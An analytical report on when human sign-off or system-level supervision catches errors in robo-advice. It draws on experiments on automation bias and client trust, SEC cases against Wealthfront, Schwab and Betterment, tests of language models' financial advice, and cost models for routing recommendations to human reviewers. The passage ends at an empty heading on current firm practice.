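Making people decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, attribute over-reliance to anchoring, which means that people agree with an AI more often if they see its decision before forming their own. Both sources support having a reviewer enter her own limit on shares before she sees the proposal.

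More independence could also lead to more wrong overrides. Suppose the change raises the invented firm's catch rate from 50% to 70%, but raises its wrong-override rate from 0.1% to 0.6%. The error rate after review would then rise from about 1.1% to 1.2%. The firm should measure both rates before and after the change, because if it looked only at the catch rate, it would think the advice had improved.

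The evidence on whether AI explanations help people is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but in an exploratory comparison in 2026 they found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations.

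The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. This could matter because, in a mathematical model in *Counting the Bandages*, a reviewer who overrates the drafter checks less and lets more errors through.

An overall suitability figure may not help reviewers much. If the invented firm tells them that 98% of recommendations are suitable, they may relax. It would be more useful to tell them that 40 of the 60 clients a day who need their money within three years get recommendations with too many shares. A firm that knew this should also change the rule.

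Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They also warn that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to oversee it. They propose, but do not test, deliberate pauses, training to recognise fatigue, rotating staff and practice that preserves expertise. At a robo-advice firm, for example, reviewers might spend one day a week advising clients from scratch.

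Faas and colleagues tried to improve the experience of eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations. The tutors disliked the repetition and their lack of contact with students and each other. A new interface let them filter which conversations to focus on, which made the task more stimulating, and share cases with colleagues, which gave them a sense of community. They still doubted whether their corrections mattered. The study was about the tutors' experience of the work, so it cannot show whether happier reviewers catch more errors.

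### Do clients follow advice more when a person is involved?

Yang and colleagues tested this in the second part of their study. In October and November 2021, they recruited 137 customers at two branches of the savings bank and excluded seven who had given the same answer throughout. For each of ten loans, the remaining 130 customers had €100 to invest or keep. They decided once without advice and again after receiving it. The researchers paid some customers according to the outcome of one randomly chosen decision.

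The researchers assigned customers at random to one of three groups.

| Source that the researchers named | Advice that customers received | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | The AI's own | 45 |
| A banker working with an AI | The bankers' most common final answer | 42 |
| A banker | The same bankers' answer, with no mention of the AI | 43 |

The AI's advice and the bankers' were identical for only four of the ten loans. On those four, customers' final decisions matched the advice 79.2% of the time when they knew that a banker had worked with the AI, and 68.3% of the time when the advice came from the AI alone. This is the cleanest comparison in the field study because only the description of the source differed, but one group had just 42 customers and the other 45.

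The researchers then ran a regression on all ten loans, adjusting for differences in the advice and for what customers had decided before seeing it. A banker's involvement raised agreement with the advice by 15.5 percentage points. The increase was 21.3 points for riskier loans and a statistically insignificant 9.4 points for less risky ones.

Customers who heard only about a banker followed the advice about as often as those who heard about a banker and an AI. They seem to have been responding to a person's involvement rather than to the combination of human and AI expertise.

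An online experiment in 2024 removed some of the remaining differences. The researchers analysed answers from 87 participants, who all received the same advice on the same ten loans, a similar description of the adviser, and the same statement that the advice was right about 70% of the time. Participants' final decisions matched the advice 71% of the time when it came from a banker working with an AI, and 65% when it came from an AI alone. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated the effect at 7.1 percentage points. This is about half the estimate from the bank, but the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

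Yang and colleagues think participants followed the banker mainly because of emotional trust, the comfort of relying on a person, especially among participants who were unsure of their own decisions. An expectation of greater accuracy does not explain the effect. Before learning who their adviser was, participants estimated on average that a banker would be right less than 70% of the time. The evidence for the trust explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because the researchers assigned the adviser at random but could only measure trust, not assign it.

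The researchers estimate that customers' final payoffs in the field study were about 45% higher with a banker's involvement than with the AI alone, mainly because of the riskier loans. Both sets of advice were right about seven of the ten loans, so following them was usually profitable.

A client of a real service might benefit less. The customers received the answer that most bankers had given, which filtered out individual bankers' odd decisions. This filtering doesn't happen when a single reviewer handles a client's file.

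### When does the extra trust harm clients?

If advice is unsuitable, the client's own doubts are the last safeguard before she invests. Seeing a reviewer's name can remove those doubts even when the advice is still wrong. Suppose a client wonders whether 80% in shares is wise for a house deposit. If she then reads that a qualified adviser has approved the portfolio, she may reasonably conclude that somebody has already considered her question.

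The percentages from the four identical loans can be used to estimate roughly the effect at the invented firm, where 40 clients a day receive unsuitable recommendations. If the advice goes out in the software's name, 68.3% of them follow it, or about 27. If a reviewer approves everything unread and the firm advertises her involvement, 79.2% follow it, or about 32, so five more clients a day act on bad advice. The reviewer would have to reduce the number of unsuitable recommendations from 40 to 34 to return to 27.

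The same trust leads about 210 more clients a day to follow suitable advice. This could be a large benefit if they would otherwise leave their retirement savings in cash for decades. Clients as a group might well gain more than they lose, but the five who lose part of a house deposit are still worse off. The firm can avoid this trade-off by making the review effective.

The effect at the bank was largest for riskier loans. If robo-advice clients respond the same way, a reviewer's approval would be most persuasive for portfolios with a lot of shares, where a mistake about the client's investment horizon costs the most.

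Clients also cannot tell a careful review from a careless one, because the message "approved by an adviser" looks the same whether the adviser spent 25 minutes on the file or three seconds. Yang and colleagues warn that a human in the loop may encourage over-reliance when trust is misplaced, and call for continuous monitoring of quality. A firm that advertises human review should therefore know how often its reviewers catch bad advice and how often they wrongly override good advice. It should also tell clients what the reviewer checked, so that the client in the invented example would know to ask about her purchase date if nobody had considered it.

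### What if the client has the final say?

In some research on robo-advice, the human in the loop is the client rather than a reviewer. Bianchi and Brière followed a large French asset manager's introduction of a robo-adviser from 2016 to 2021. In *Do robots make us better investors?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2025), Bianchi explains that the service recommended portfolios and alerted investors when they needed to rebalance. Investors could accept, adapt or ignore its suggestions, which no employee had to approve.

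The data covered more than 18,000 subscribers and 20,000 people who had looked at the service but declined it. After subscribing, investors logged in more often, took more risk and adjusted their portfolios more. The alerts made them more likely to rebalance, and they typically followed the robo-adviser's recommendation when they did. They also earned higher returns than non-users, though part of that difference could reflect the extra risk or the kind of person who subscribes.

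The researchers also simulated automatic rebalancing of every portfolio and found that returns would have been only slightly better. Bianchi concludes that keeping humans in the loop costs little and may help them learn. The finding supports leaving the decision with investors, but it can't show that a firm's reviewers would improve the advice.

Investors were also much less likely to follow the alerts when share prices were falling. Rebalancing then usually means buying more shares, which many people find difficult. Someone saving for retirement could miss part of a recovery by ignoring the alert, but the invented client would be better off ignoring it, because following it would mean putting more of her house deposit into shares.

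However, clients can't be relied on to ignore the bad recommendations. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 people chose between an algorithm's predictions and those of an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and this share rose by seven percentage points if they could monitor and adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and the option to intervene made the final decisions less accurate.

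## Which failures would each arrangement catch?

A reviewer sees one client's file at a time, while a system overseer can compare thousands of results. Three SEC cases against robo-advisers show how this difference matters. Recent tests of language models also reveal errors that older services could not make.

All three firms ran rule-based services. The SEC did not consider whether sign-off would have prevented the failures, so the judgements here about what a reviewer could have seen are this report's own.

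### Wealthfront: losses that clients could not use

Wealthfront offered tax-loss harvesting. The software sells a fund that has fallen in price and buys a similar one, so the client can set the loss against taxable gains or income while keeping the portfolio much the same. If the client's account buys the original fund back within 30 days, the sale is a "wash sale" under US tax rules and the client cannot use the loss that year.

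From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid trades that might trigger wash sales, but its software did not do this, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018). Rebalancing or a trade requested by the client could cause a wash sale. At least 31% of the accounts enrolled in tax-loss harvesting had some wash sales, but between 2014 and 2016 wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the losses harvested. In one of the SEC's first enforcement actions against robo-advisers, Wealthfront paid a penalty of 250,000 US dollars, which also covered failings in its advertising and in its payments to bloggers.

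The effect on a typical client was tiny. According to a statement that RIABiz (2018) printed, the average client harvested losses of 5.67% a year instead of 5.8%. On a $100,000 portfolio, that is $130 less in harvested losses. At a 30% tax rate, the client would pay about $39 more tax that year and might recover it later, because a wash sale postpones the use of a loss.

A reviewer who approved the client's first portfolio could not have seen the problem, because the software had not yet made the trades. If she had also reviewed every later trade, each would have looked sensible by itself. The sale produced a useful loss, and the purchase two weeks later restored the target mix. To catch the problem, she would have had to compare the dates of the two trades.

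Software can search every account for such pairs overnight. An employee could also have found the fault by reading trading histories, since 31% of accounts were affected and a random sample of ten would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. But either method required someone to think of testing the firm's promise against its code. The SEC found that Wealthfront had no adequate written procedure for checking that its description matched its practice.

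### Schwab: cash that earned money for the firm

From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told its robo-advice clients that a "disciplined" method determined how much of their portfolios to hold in cash. Its own analyses showed that the cash would make clients less money under most market conditions, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). The portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% in cash, which Schwab used to generate revenue, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients.

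Suppose a firm puts an extra 10% of a retirement saver's £30,000 into cash. If shares beat cash by 4% a year, the extra cash costs her about £120 a year in expected returns. A reviewer would probably see a slightly cautious portfolio and approve it. More cash would even improve the portfolio of the invented client with the house deposit. The reviewer couldn't learn from either client's file that the firm profits from the cash.

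Routine monitoring would not have caught this either. The software put the intended amount of cash into each portfolio, so an alert for unusual allocations would not have gone off. Schwab already had the analysis it needed. Supervision could have helped only if somebody with no stake in the revenue had compared the portfolios with and without the extra cash, read the explanation given to clients, and had the authority to change the portfolios or the explanation.

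### Betterment: three faults in one service

Betterment's tax-loss harvesting failed in several ways between 2015 and 2019. Over 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023). Betterment settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $9 million penalty. In its announcement, Betterment (2023) said the problems amounted to less than 1% of the losses it had harvested since launching the service.

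| Fault | Period | Accounts that lost benefits | Total loss, US dollars | Average loss, US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning every other day instead of daily | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | 1.9 million | 76 |
| Undisclosed limits for clients with several portfolios | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | 1 million | About 310 |
| Two coding errors | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | 1.1 million | About 1,570 |

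Betterment reduced the scanning because of limits on its trading volume. It did not analyse the effect on clients at the time, and it kept advertising daily scans. A reviewer could not have seen the change in a client's file, because a skipped scan produces no trade to review. Whoever approved the software change could have found the outdated claim by searching the firm's marketing for the word "daily".

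In July 2017 Betterment adopted a written policy requiring its compliance staff to consider whether software changes affected what it told clients, but the claim about daily scans remained until 2019. Until April 2021 the firm lacked adequate procedures to make sure its engineers and compliance staff talked to each other.

The limits on clients with several portfolios were meant to avoid wash sales. Some clients combined a Betterment portfolio with one from an outside manager, and both might hold the same fund, so the software stopped harvesting losses on some of the overlapping investments. Betterment had dealt with the problem that Wealthfront ignored, but it did not tell clients that they would harvest fewer losses. A reviewer could have warned a client who was choosing a second portfolio, but only if the reviewer had learned about the limits from a source other than Betterment's own documents.

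The coding errors switched off harvesting for clients who had switched it on. One affected at least 150 accounts for nearly three years, and the other affected over 600 joint trust accounts. A person could have spotted either error in a single file if it showed both the client's choice and whether the service was running. A reviewer who approved the portfolio once, before the client received it, would probably not have checked either.

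People outside the firm found both errors. An outside adviser asked about harvesting in its clients' accounts, and a client's question exposed the fault in the joint trust accounts. Betterment then repaired the code but left many of the other affected clients without compensation. In the trust case it told none of them, because it wrongly concluded that the error had not harmed anyone. A close look at one account revealed the fault, but finding the other 600 required a search of the whole database.

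An overseer could have caught the errors much sooner by comparing the number of clients who had chosen harvesting with the number of accounts the software scanned each night. If those totals were 100,000 and 99,240, for example, 760 accounts would be missing. But this check requires accurate records of who had enabled the service, which Betterment did not keep from March 2016 to October 2017.

These cases do not show that mismatches like the house deposit are rare. A regulator can compare a firm's public promise with its code, but a client whose portfolio doesn't suit her may never complain.

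### False facts from language models

According to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*, the UK consumer organisation Which? tested six AI tools in September 2025 on 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights, and its experts marked the answers. National Technology News' *Which? research finds AI tools giving ‘inaccurate and risky advice’* gives overall scores of 55% for Meta AI, 64% for ChatGPT, 68% for Copilot and 69% for Gemini. These scores cover every topic and include marks for clarity and ethical responsibility as well as accuracy, so they are not financial error rates.

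In one question, Which? deliberately gave the annual allowance for an ISA, a UK tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000 and asked how to invest it. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the error. A reviewer who knows the limit could correct it in seconds. A firm could also block any recommendation to pay more than £20,000 into an ISA in one year, though such a rule might miss the amount in a chatbot's free text.

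Tax questions deserve particular attention. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) describes a test in which a jury of language models ranked other models' answers to 504 personal-finance questions from Reddit. Errors were most common on taxes and insurance and least common on budgeting and debt, though the rankings do not give an overall error rate. Answers often stayed relevant even when they were wrong, so a reviewer should not assume an answer is correct because it includes the client's own figures and deadlines.

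### Missed circumstances

A language model can repeat everything a client says and still base its portfolio on only a few of those details. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models 1,000 made-up client profiles and a list of 20 investment products. They fitted simpler statistical models to predict each language model's allocations from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions.

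| Model | Weight of stated risk tolerance in predicting the share allocation | The same, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

They summarised this concentration as

$$FC = \sum_j s_j^2$$

where $s_j$ is the weight of detail $j$. If ten details mattered equally, the result would be 0.1, and if only one mattered, it would be 1. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for its allocation to shares, nearly all of it from risk tolerance alone ($0.882^2 \approx 0.78$).

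The invented client has a similar problem. She says she is comfortable with risk, and a model that relies mainly on that answer will tend to recommend shares. The study doesn't show how often this would happen, because Ross and Lo measured sensitivity to clients' details rather than the number of unsuitable portfolios. Their shortest investment period was also one to five years, so it doesn't separate clients who plan to buy a house in two years from those who plan to buy in five.

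Ross and Lo argue that checking individual outputs cannot reveal this failure, because each recommendation may look reasonable. A reviewer could still notice that 80% in shares does not suit the invented client, but she couldn't tell from that file whether the model had made an isolated mistake or routinely gave little weight to clients' horizons.

An overseer can find out whether the model uses a detail about a client by changing only that detail and running the model again, but she has to choose the right test. The invented firm described earlier tested that shortening a client's horizon never increased the client's allocation to shares. A model that ignores the horizon would pass, because the allocation would not change. The test should also require the allocation to fall below the firm's limit when the horizon drops to two years.

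### Inconsistent answers

Clients often change their answers about risk, and language models can turn a small change into a very different portfolio. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used a US survey that asked households about their willingness to take risk in 2007 and again in 2009. In 41% of the households where the same person answered both times, that person chose a different one of the four answers in 2009.

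The researchers gave 800 of these households' profiles to seven models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Mistral Large 4 and Grok 4.7. They changed only the risk answer.

| Comparison | Average change in the recommended share allocation, by model |
|---|---|
| The same prompt twice | 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points |
| 2007 answer against 2009 answer, all households | 10.5 to 16.3 points |
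| The same, only households whose answer changed | 24 to 35 points |

Most of the variation therefore came from the clients' answers rather than randomness in the models. Some people's attitudes may really have changed during the 2008 financial crisis, but a smaller test with answers collected six months apart, with no crisis in between, gave similar results. Bakshi and colleagues did not measure harm or claim to know the right portfolio for anyone.

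A reviewer who sees one answer and one recommendation cannot know what the client would have received if they had answered differently on another day. An overseer can run the same profile with both answers, and the researchers' main audit cost only about 98 dollars in fees.

Fixing the problem is harder. When the researchers told the models that risk answers were unreliable, the models gave people who had refused to take any risk an average of 22% in shares instead of 4%. Asking the client about a changed answer worked better. In a scripted test with 200 households, the unwanted change in the allocation fell from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client said that the new answer was a mistake, and the models still responded fully when the client said that it was deliberate. Real clients will give less clear replies.

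Either the software or a reviewer could ask that question, but it would not help the invented client, who would truthfully confirm that she is comfortable with risk. Somebody also has to ask her when she needs the money.

### Small errors and unusual clients

The average affected client lost less than 25 dollars a year because Betterment reduced its scanning. A reviewer would not notice such a small shortfall in one account, since clients' harvested losses vary with their deposits, funds and the market. The total shortfall came to 1.9 million dollars across 25,000 accounts over three years.

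Comparing groups makes a small error visible because the ordinary differences between clients tend to average out. Suppose annual tax benefits have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 500 dollars. If the firm scans $n$ accounts daily and another $n$ every other day, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 12,500 accounts in each group, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is about 6 dollars. A difference of 24 dollars would be nearly four times as large and very unlikely to be due to chance. In a single account, 24 dollars is only about a twentieth of the standard deviation.

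Averaging hides an unusual client for the same reason. If the invented firm moved the client with the house deposit from 80% in shares to 20%, the day's average across 2,000 clients would fall by 0.03 percentage points. If allocations have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance moves that average by about 0.6 points from day to day, so an overseer who watched only the average would not notice the change.

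The overseer can detect her case by looking separately at the 60 clients a day who need their money within three years. If 40 of them have 80% in shares and the other 20 have 20%, the group's average is 60%, which is plainly too high. The overseer can separate out this group only because the firm records the purchase date.

Suppose another client already owns £200,000 of shares in the bank where she works, and the questionnaire never asks about it. Her record looks the same as those of hundreds of people whom the portfolio suits, so no analysis of the data can pick her out. A reviewer who reads only the file will miss the problem too, but one who phones her might learn about the shares.

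### Comparing the two arrangements

The table assumes a careful reviewer and a competent overseer, both with enough time. Real reviewers often catch less, as the experiments on automation bias showed. The ratings are judgements based on these cases and tests, not measured catch rates.

| Error type | Sign-off before delivery | Supervision at design and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Individual mismatch | Good, if the reviewer sees the client's original answers or speaks to her | Good if somebody has written a rule for it; otherwise poor, because averages hide one client |
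| False statement | Good for a mistake in one report that the reviewer can check; poor if the firm's own documents repeat it | Good for a standard claim that staff can test against the software; poor for a new sentence that a language model writes for one client |
| Inconsistent advice | Poor, because the reviewer sees only one version, though she can ask the client to confirm a changed answer | Good, because the overseer can run the same client several times |
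| Coding fault | Poor if it appears after approval or only across several trades | Good, if accurate records let the firm compare what clients chose with what the software did |
| Conflicted product design | Poor, because the portfolio may look prudent and the file does not show the firm's motive | Fair, but only if an independent person examines the design and can change it |
| Drift | Poor, because each file can look normal while the mix of clients or the market changes | Good, if the firm measures the characteristic that is changing |

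## What does review cost, and which cases justify it?

A careful reviewer can catch a mismatch that no rule covers, but only if the firm pays for the time she needs to read the file. Reviewing every recommendation would cost the invented firm far more than it would save its clients. A mixed system, which sends reviewers only the cases that are fairly likely to be wrong, can do better for less money.

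### Staffing full sign-off

Suppose a proper review takes six minutes. The firm's 2,000 daily recommendations then need 200 hours of review. A reviewer who sets aside six hours a day for files, and is busy for 85% of that time, does 5.1 hours of review, so the firm needs 40 reviewers. At £50 an hour, the direct cost is £5 a review, or £10,000 a day. If the firm pays all 40 people for an eight-hour day, including breaks and meetings, it spends £16,000 a day, or £8 a review.

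*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs multiplied by the review time each one needs cannot exceed the time reviewers have. If the firm hired ten reviewers instead of 40, they would have 60 hours between them, or at most 1.8 minutes a file. The firm could still call this sign-off, but the reviews would get worse. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions reduce the time an examiner gets for each application. Examiners then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

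*Flow-by-Flow* also argues that such shortages tend to last. The firm can't drop the review because it or its reviewers remain accountable for errors, and AI can increase the number of outputs faster than the firm can hire and train people.

### How long would clients wait?

In a simple model of a queue, files arrive at random, one reviewer deals with them in order, and some reviews take much longer than others. The average time between a file's arrival and her decision is

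$$T = \frac{s}{1-u}$$

where $s$ is the average review time and $u$ is the share of her time that she is busy. With six-minute reviews, a client waits 40 minutes in total if the reviewer is busy 85% of the time, and 120 minutes if she is busy 95% of the time. A manager who fills the reviewer's last spare minutes therefore gets about 12% more files out of her and triples the wait.

Teams that share one queue finish files much sooner, because a file waits only when every reviewer is busy. In the same model, with 40 reviewers sharing a queue, a file takes just over six minutes on average, including any wait, at 85% utilisation and about eight at 95%. The firm should therefore avoid giving each reviewer her own list of clients, unless knowing the client makes her reviews much better.

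Opening hours may matter more than any of this. A client who finishes the questionnaire at 9 p.m. waits until morning for a review, however many reviewers the firm employs. That delay hardly matters to someone investing for 30 years, but it would greatly change a chatbot that normally answers within seconds.

### Can the fee pay for a review?

Betterment and Wealthfront have both charged 0.25% a year for their standard portfolio services. The table applies that rate to accounts of different sizes. The last column includes a 25-minute phone call like the one to the invented client, which brings the cost of a review to about £26.

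| Account | First year's fee | Share taken by a six-minute review | Share taken by a review and a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £2.50 | 200% | 1,033% |
| £5,000 | £12.50 | 40% | 207% |
| £30,000 | £75 | 7% | 34% |
| £100,000 | £250 | 2% | 10% |

A single review is affordable for the client with the house deposit, but it costs two years' fees for someone with £1,000. The firm also has to pay for software, compliance and customer service out of the same fee. If the firm capped the cost of a review at 10% of the first year's fee, it would need a minimum account of £20,000.

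Such a minimum would exclude some of the people robo-advice was supposed to help. According to Feng and colleagues, automated services widened access by lowering costs and reaching groups that human advisers had traditionally underserved. Suppose 200 of the day's 2,000 clients have accounts below the minimum and leave. At the firm's usual error rate, 196 of them would have received suitable advice and four would not. Reviewers who caught half the errors would have helped two of those four.

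How much the 196 lose depends on what they do next. Someone who keeps a small emergency fund in a savings account may lose nothing, while someone who leaves her retirement savings in cash for decades could lose a lot. Others may ask a general-purpose chatbot, which offers no suitability assessment or recourse. A flat £5 charge for the review would keep the service open to everyone, but it would take 0.5% of a £1,000 account, twice the annual fee.

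### When is one case worth reviewing?

The firm can save most of this money by reviewing only some recommendations. The simplest rule comes from the standard cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to work from 1977. The system sends a recommendation to a person if the probability of a fault is greater than the review cost divided by the loss a fault would cause. If a review costs £5 and unsuitable advice costs the client £500, the threshold is 1%.

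That threshold is too low, because it assumes that review always works. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the firm has to pay for two reviews of unsuitable advice to correct one, and the threshold rises to 2%. Reviewers also spoil some suitable advice. Let $p$ be the chance that a recommendation is unsuitable, $L$ the loss from unsuitable advice, $M$ the loss from a wrong override and $k$ the cost of a review, with $c$ and $b$ as the catch rate and wrong-override rate from earlier. Review is worthwhile if

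$$pcL - (1-p)bM > k$$

The first term is the expected saving from errors that the reviewer corrects, and the second is the expected loss from errors that she adds. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{k + bM}{cL + bM}$$

With a catch rate of 50%, a wrong-override rate of 1%, both losses at £500 and a review cost of £5, the threshold is 10/255, or 3.9%, almost four times the threshold in the simple model.

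The firm's average recommendation has a 2% chance of being unsuitable, well below the threshold. Reviewing it reduces the client's expected losses from the software's errors by £5 but adds £4.90 in expected losses from the reviewer's errors, a net saving of 10p. Signing off every recommendation would therefore cost £10,000 a day and save clients about £200 a day.

The result is very different for the 60 clients a day who need their money within three years, because 40 of them get too many shares. Reviewing all 60 would cost the firm £300 a day and save clients about £9,900, an average of about £165 per review. The 20% cap on shares would be cheaper still, and it would free reviewers to look for problems that no rule covers.

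*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads financial documents and shows that review is sometimes not worth its cost even when the software is certain to be wrong. At the invented firm, this happens if the loss is £10 or less, because a reviewer who catches half of the errors would save at most £5. The paper also warns that a real model may need to account for differences in reviewers' skill and for errors that occur together.

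The choice of $L$ also depends on whose loss the firm counts. The rule treats a pound a client loses the same as a pound the firm spends. A firm that expected to compensate only one client in ten might use £50 for both losses instead of £500, which would raise its threshold from 3.9% to about 22%. A regulator should therefore ask whether a firm has a routing rule and how it chose the figures in it.

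Better software may reduce errors more cheaply than review does. *Counting the Bandages* describes a small test in which a cheaper AI model drafted 20 sets of documents and an AI reviewer checked them, while a stronger model did the same work without review. No errors escaped in either arrangement, but the reviewed one cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. The test involved no human reviewers or investment advice, so it is a reason to make the same comparison for robo-advice, but the result may differ.

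### Do high stakes justify review?

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) calls for oversight in proportion to risk and associates on-the-loop supervision with low-risk systems. A large sum raises the risk, but under the routing rule it does not by itself justify requiring a person to approve the recommendation, because the reviewer's mistakes also become more expensive as the sum grows.

| Loss from either kind of error | Chance of an error needed to justify review |
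|---|---|
| £100 | 11.8% |
| £500 | 3.9% |
| £5,000 | 2.2% |
| £50,000 | 2.0% |

When $L$ and $M$ are equal, the threshold never falls below $b/(b+c)$, which is about 2% here. For example, if the software has a 1% chance of being wrong about a large pension transfer and either kind of error would cost £50,000, review would prevent £250 of expected losses and cause £495, so the client would be better off without it even if it were free.

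A firm can respond to high stakes by improving the review. If it gave an experienced adviser an hour with the file and required a colleague to confirm any change, the catch rate might rise to 80% and the wrong-override rate fall to 0.2%. The minimum threshold would then be about 0.25%, low enough to justify reviewing the transfer.

The errors a reviewer catches may also cost clients more than the errors she introduces. If $M$ is a quarter of $L$, the minimum threshold falls to 0.5%. Asking the client a question before changing anything would lower $M$ further, because a false alarm would then usually cause a short delay.

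### What should trigger a review?

A firm rarely knows $p$ for an individual client, so it must rely on warning signs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes putting a person in the loop for decisions above a set value or about vulnerable people, and monitoring the rest. It also warns that reviewers start approving decisions without properly checking them when the volume is high, so flagging too many files undermines the review.

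| Trigger | Effect on the calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory answers | Raises $p$ | A client whose answers agree with each other but not with the portfolio |
| Signs of vulnerability | Raises $L$, and sometimes $p$ | A client who does not mention an illness or a bereavement |
| Large transfer | Raises both $L$ and $M$ | A small sum that is all the client has |
| Low model confidence | Raises $p$, if the confidence score is accurate | A mistake that the model makes confidently |

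A large transfer is the weakest of these triggers on its own, because a larger sum does not make the advice more likely to be wrong. The firm could instead flag transfers above a certain share of the client's total savings. This would flag the hypothetical client, whose £30,000 is everything she has, if the questionnaire asked whether she had other savings.

Using low confidence as a reason for review needs the most care. Developers can test a machine-learning model's confidence scores by checking whether, for example, about 5% of the recommendations with a stated 5% chance of error turn out to be unsuitable. A language model's stated confidence is itself generated text, which the firm would have to test in the same way before using it. A purely rule-based service has no comparable score, but it can flag clients who are close to a cut-off, such as those with a risk score of 3.51 when the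 cut-off is 3.5.

A single confidence threshold also doesn't suit every recommendation. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, shows that the right threshold depends on what the software decided, because false alarms and misses cause different losses. In robo-advice, suppose wrongly leaving a client in shares costs £2,000 and wrongly leaving her in cash costs £200. When the software recommends shares, a missed error costs £2,000 and a wrong override costs £200, so review is worthwhile above a 0.7% chance of error. When it recommends cash, the losses are reversed and the threshold is 21%. A firm that flagged every case with more than a 5% chance of error would review too few share portfolios and too many cash ones.

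If more files deserve review than the team can handle, the same paper recommends choosing those with the largest expected saving, which aren't always the ones most likely to be wrong. A recommendation with a 20% chance of costing someone £40 isn't worth a £5 review, but reviewing one with a 5% chance of costing the invented client £7,200 saves over £100 on average, after the cost of review. Because the team takes the most valuable cases first, each additional reviewer saves less than the one before.

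A backlog also raises the threshold. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the cost of delaying everyone else in the queue in the cost of a review. If a rush before the end of the tax year raised $k$ from £5 to £10, the invented firm's threshold would rise from 3.9% to 5.9%. This is efficient in theory, but a client whose recommendation had a 5% chance of being wrong would get a review in June but not in March, during the rush. A firm that can predict the rush should hire temporary reviewers instead of raising the threshold.

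*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of US food benefits, suggests that targeted review saves money. Checking high-risk categories alone cost a median of 4.2 times as much as combining those checks with AI flags if each flag took ten minutes to check, and 8 times as much if each took two and a half minutes. However, the simulation assumed that quicker checks of the flags would correct just as many errors, and the patent evidence gives good reason to doubt that.

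### Missed flags

The invented client would set off none of the four triggers in their usual form. Her answers are consistent, she shows no sign of vulnerability, £30,000 is not an unusual sum, and nothing would cause software that averages her scores to report low confidence. A mixed system would therefore send her the recommendation without human review.

Suppose the triggers flag 200 of the firm's 2,000 recommendations for the day, including 24 of the 40 unsuitable ones. Reviewers catch half of those 24, so 28 unsuitable recommendations still reach clients: 12 that a reviewer missed and 16 that no reviewer saw. The table also includes the suitable recommendations that reviewers spoil.

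| Arrangement | Direct cost a day | Unsuitable advice if $b$ = 1% | Unsuitable advice if $b$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | £0 | 40 | 40 |
| Review of 200 flagged cases | £1,000 | About 30 | About 28 |
| Full sign-off | £10,000 | About 40 | About 22 |

If reviewers wrongly change 1% of suitable advice, the mixed system produces less unsuitable advice than full sign-off, at a tenth of the cost. If reviewers are more careful, full sign-off protects six more clients a day than the mixed system. The extra review costs the firm about £1,500 for each additional client protected, which is worth paying if unsuitable advice typically costs a client more than that.

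The mixed system has another weakness that the table doesn't show. A firm that reads only flagged files never learns about the 16 errors among the others, so the triggers will appear from its records to work well. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* makes the related point that the routing rule minimises costs only to the extent that the estimates behind it are accurate and calibrated. If the software puts the chance of an error at 1% when it is actually 5%, it will let the case through without review.

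The firm therefore has to read some unflagged files too. Reading fifty random ones a day would cost £250 and give about an 89% chance of including at least one of these errors within a week, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it. The firm should mix these files in with the flagged ones and remove the labels, because reviewers may otherwise assume that an unflagged file is fine.

### What do firms do now?

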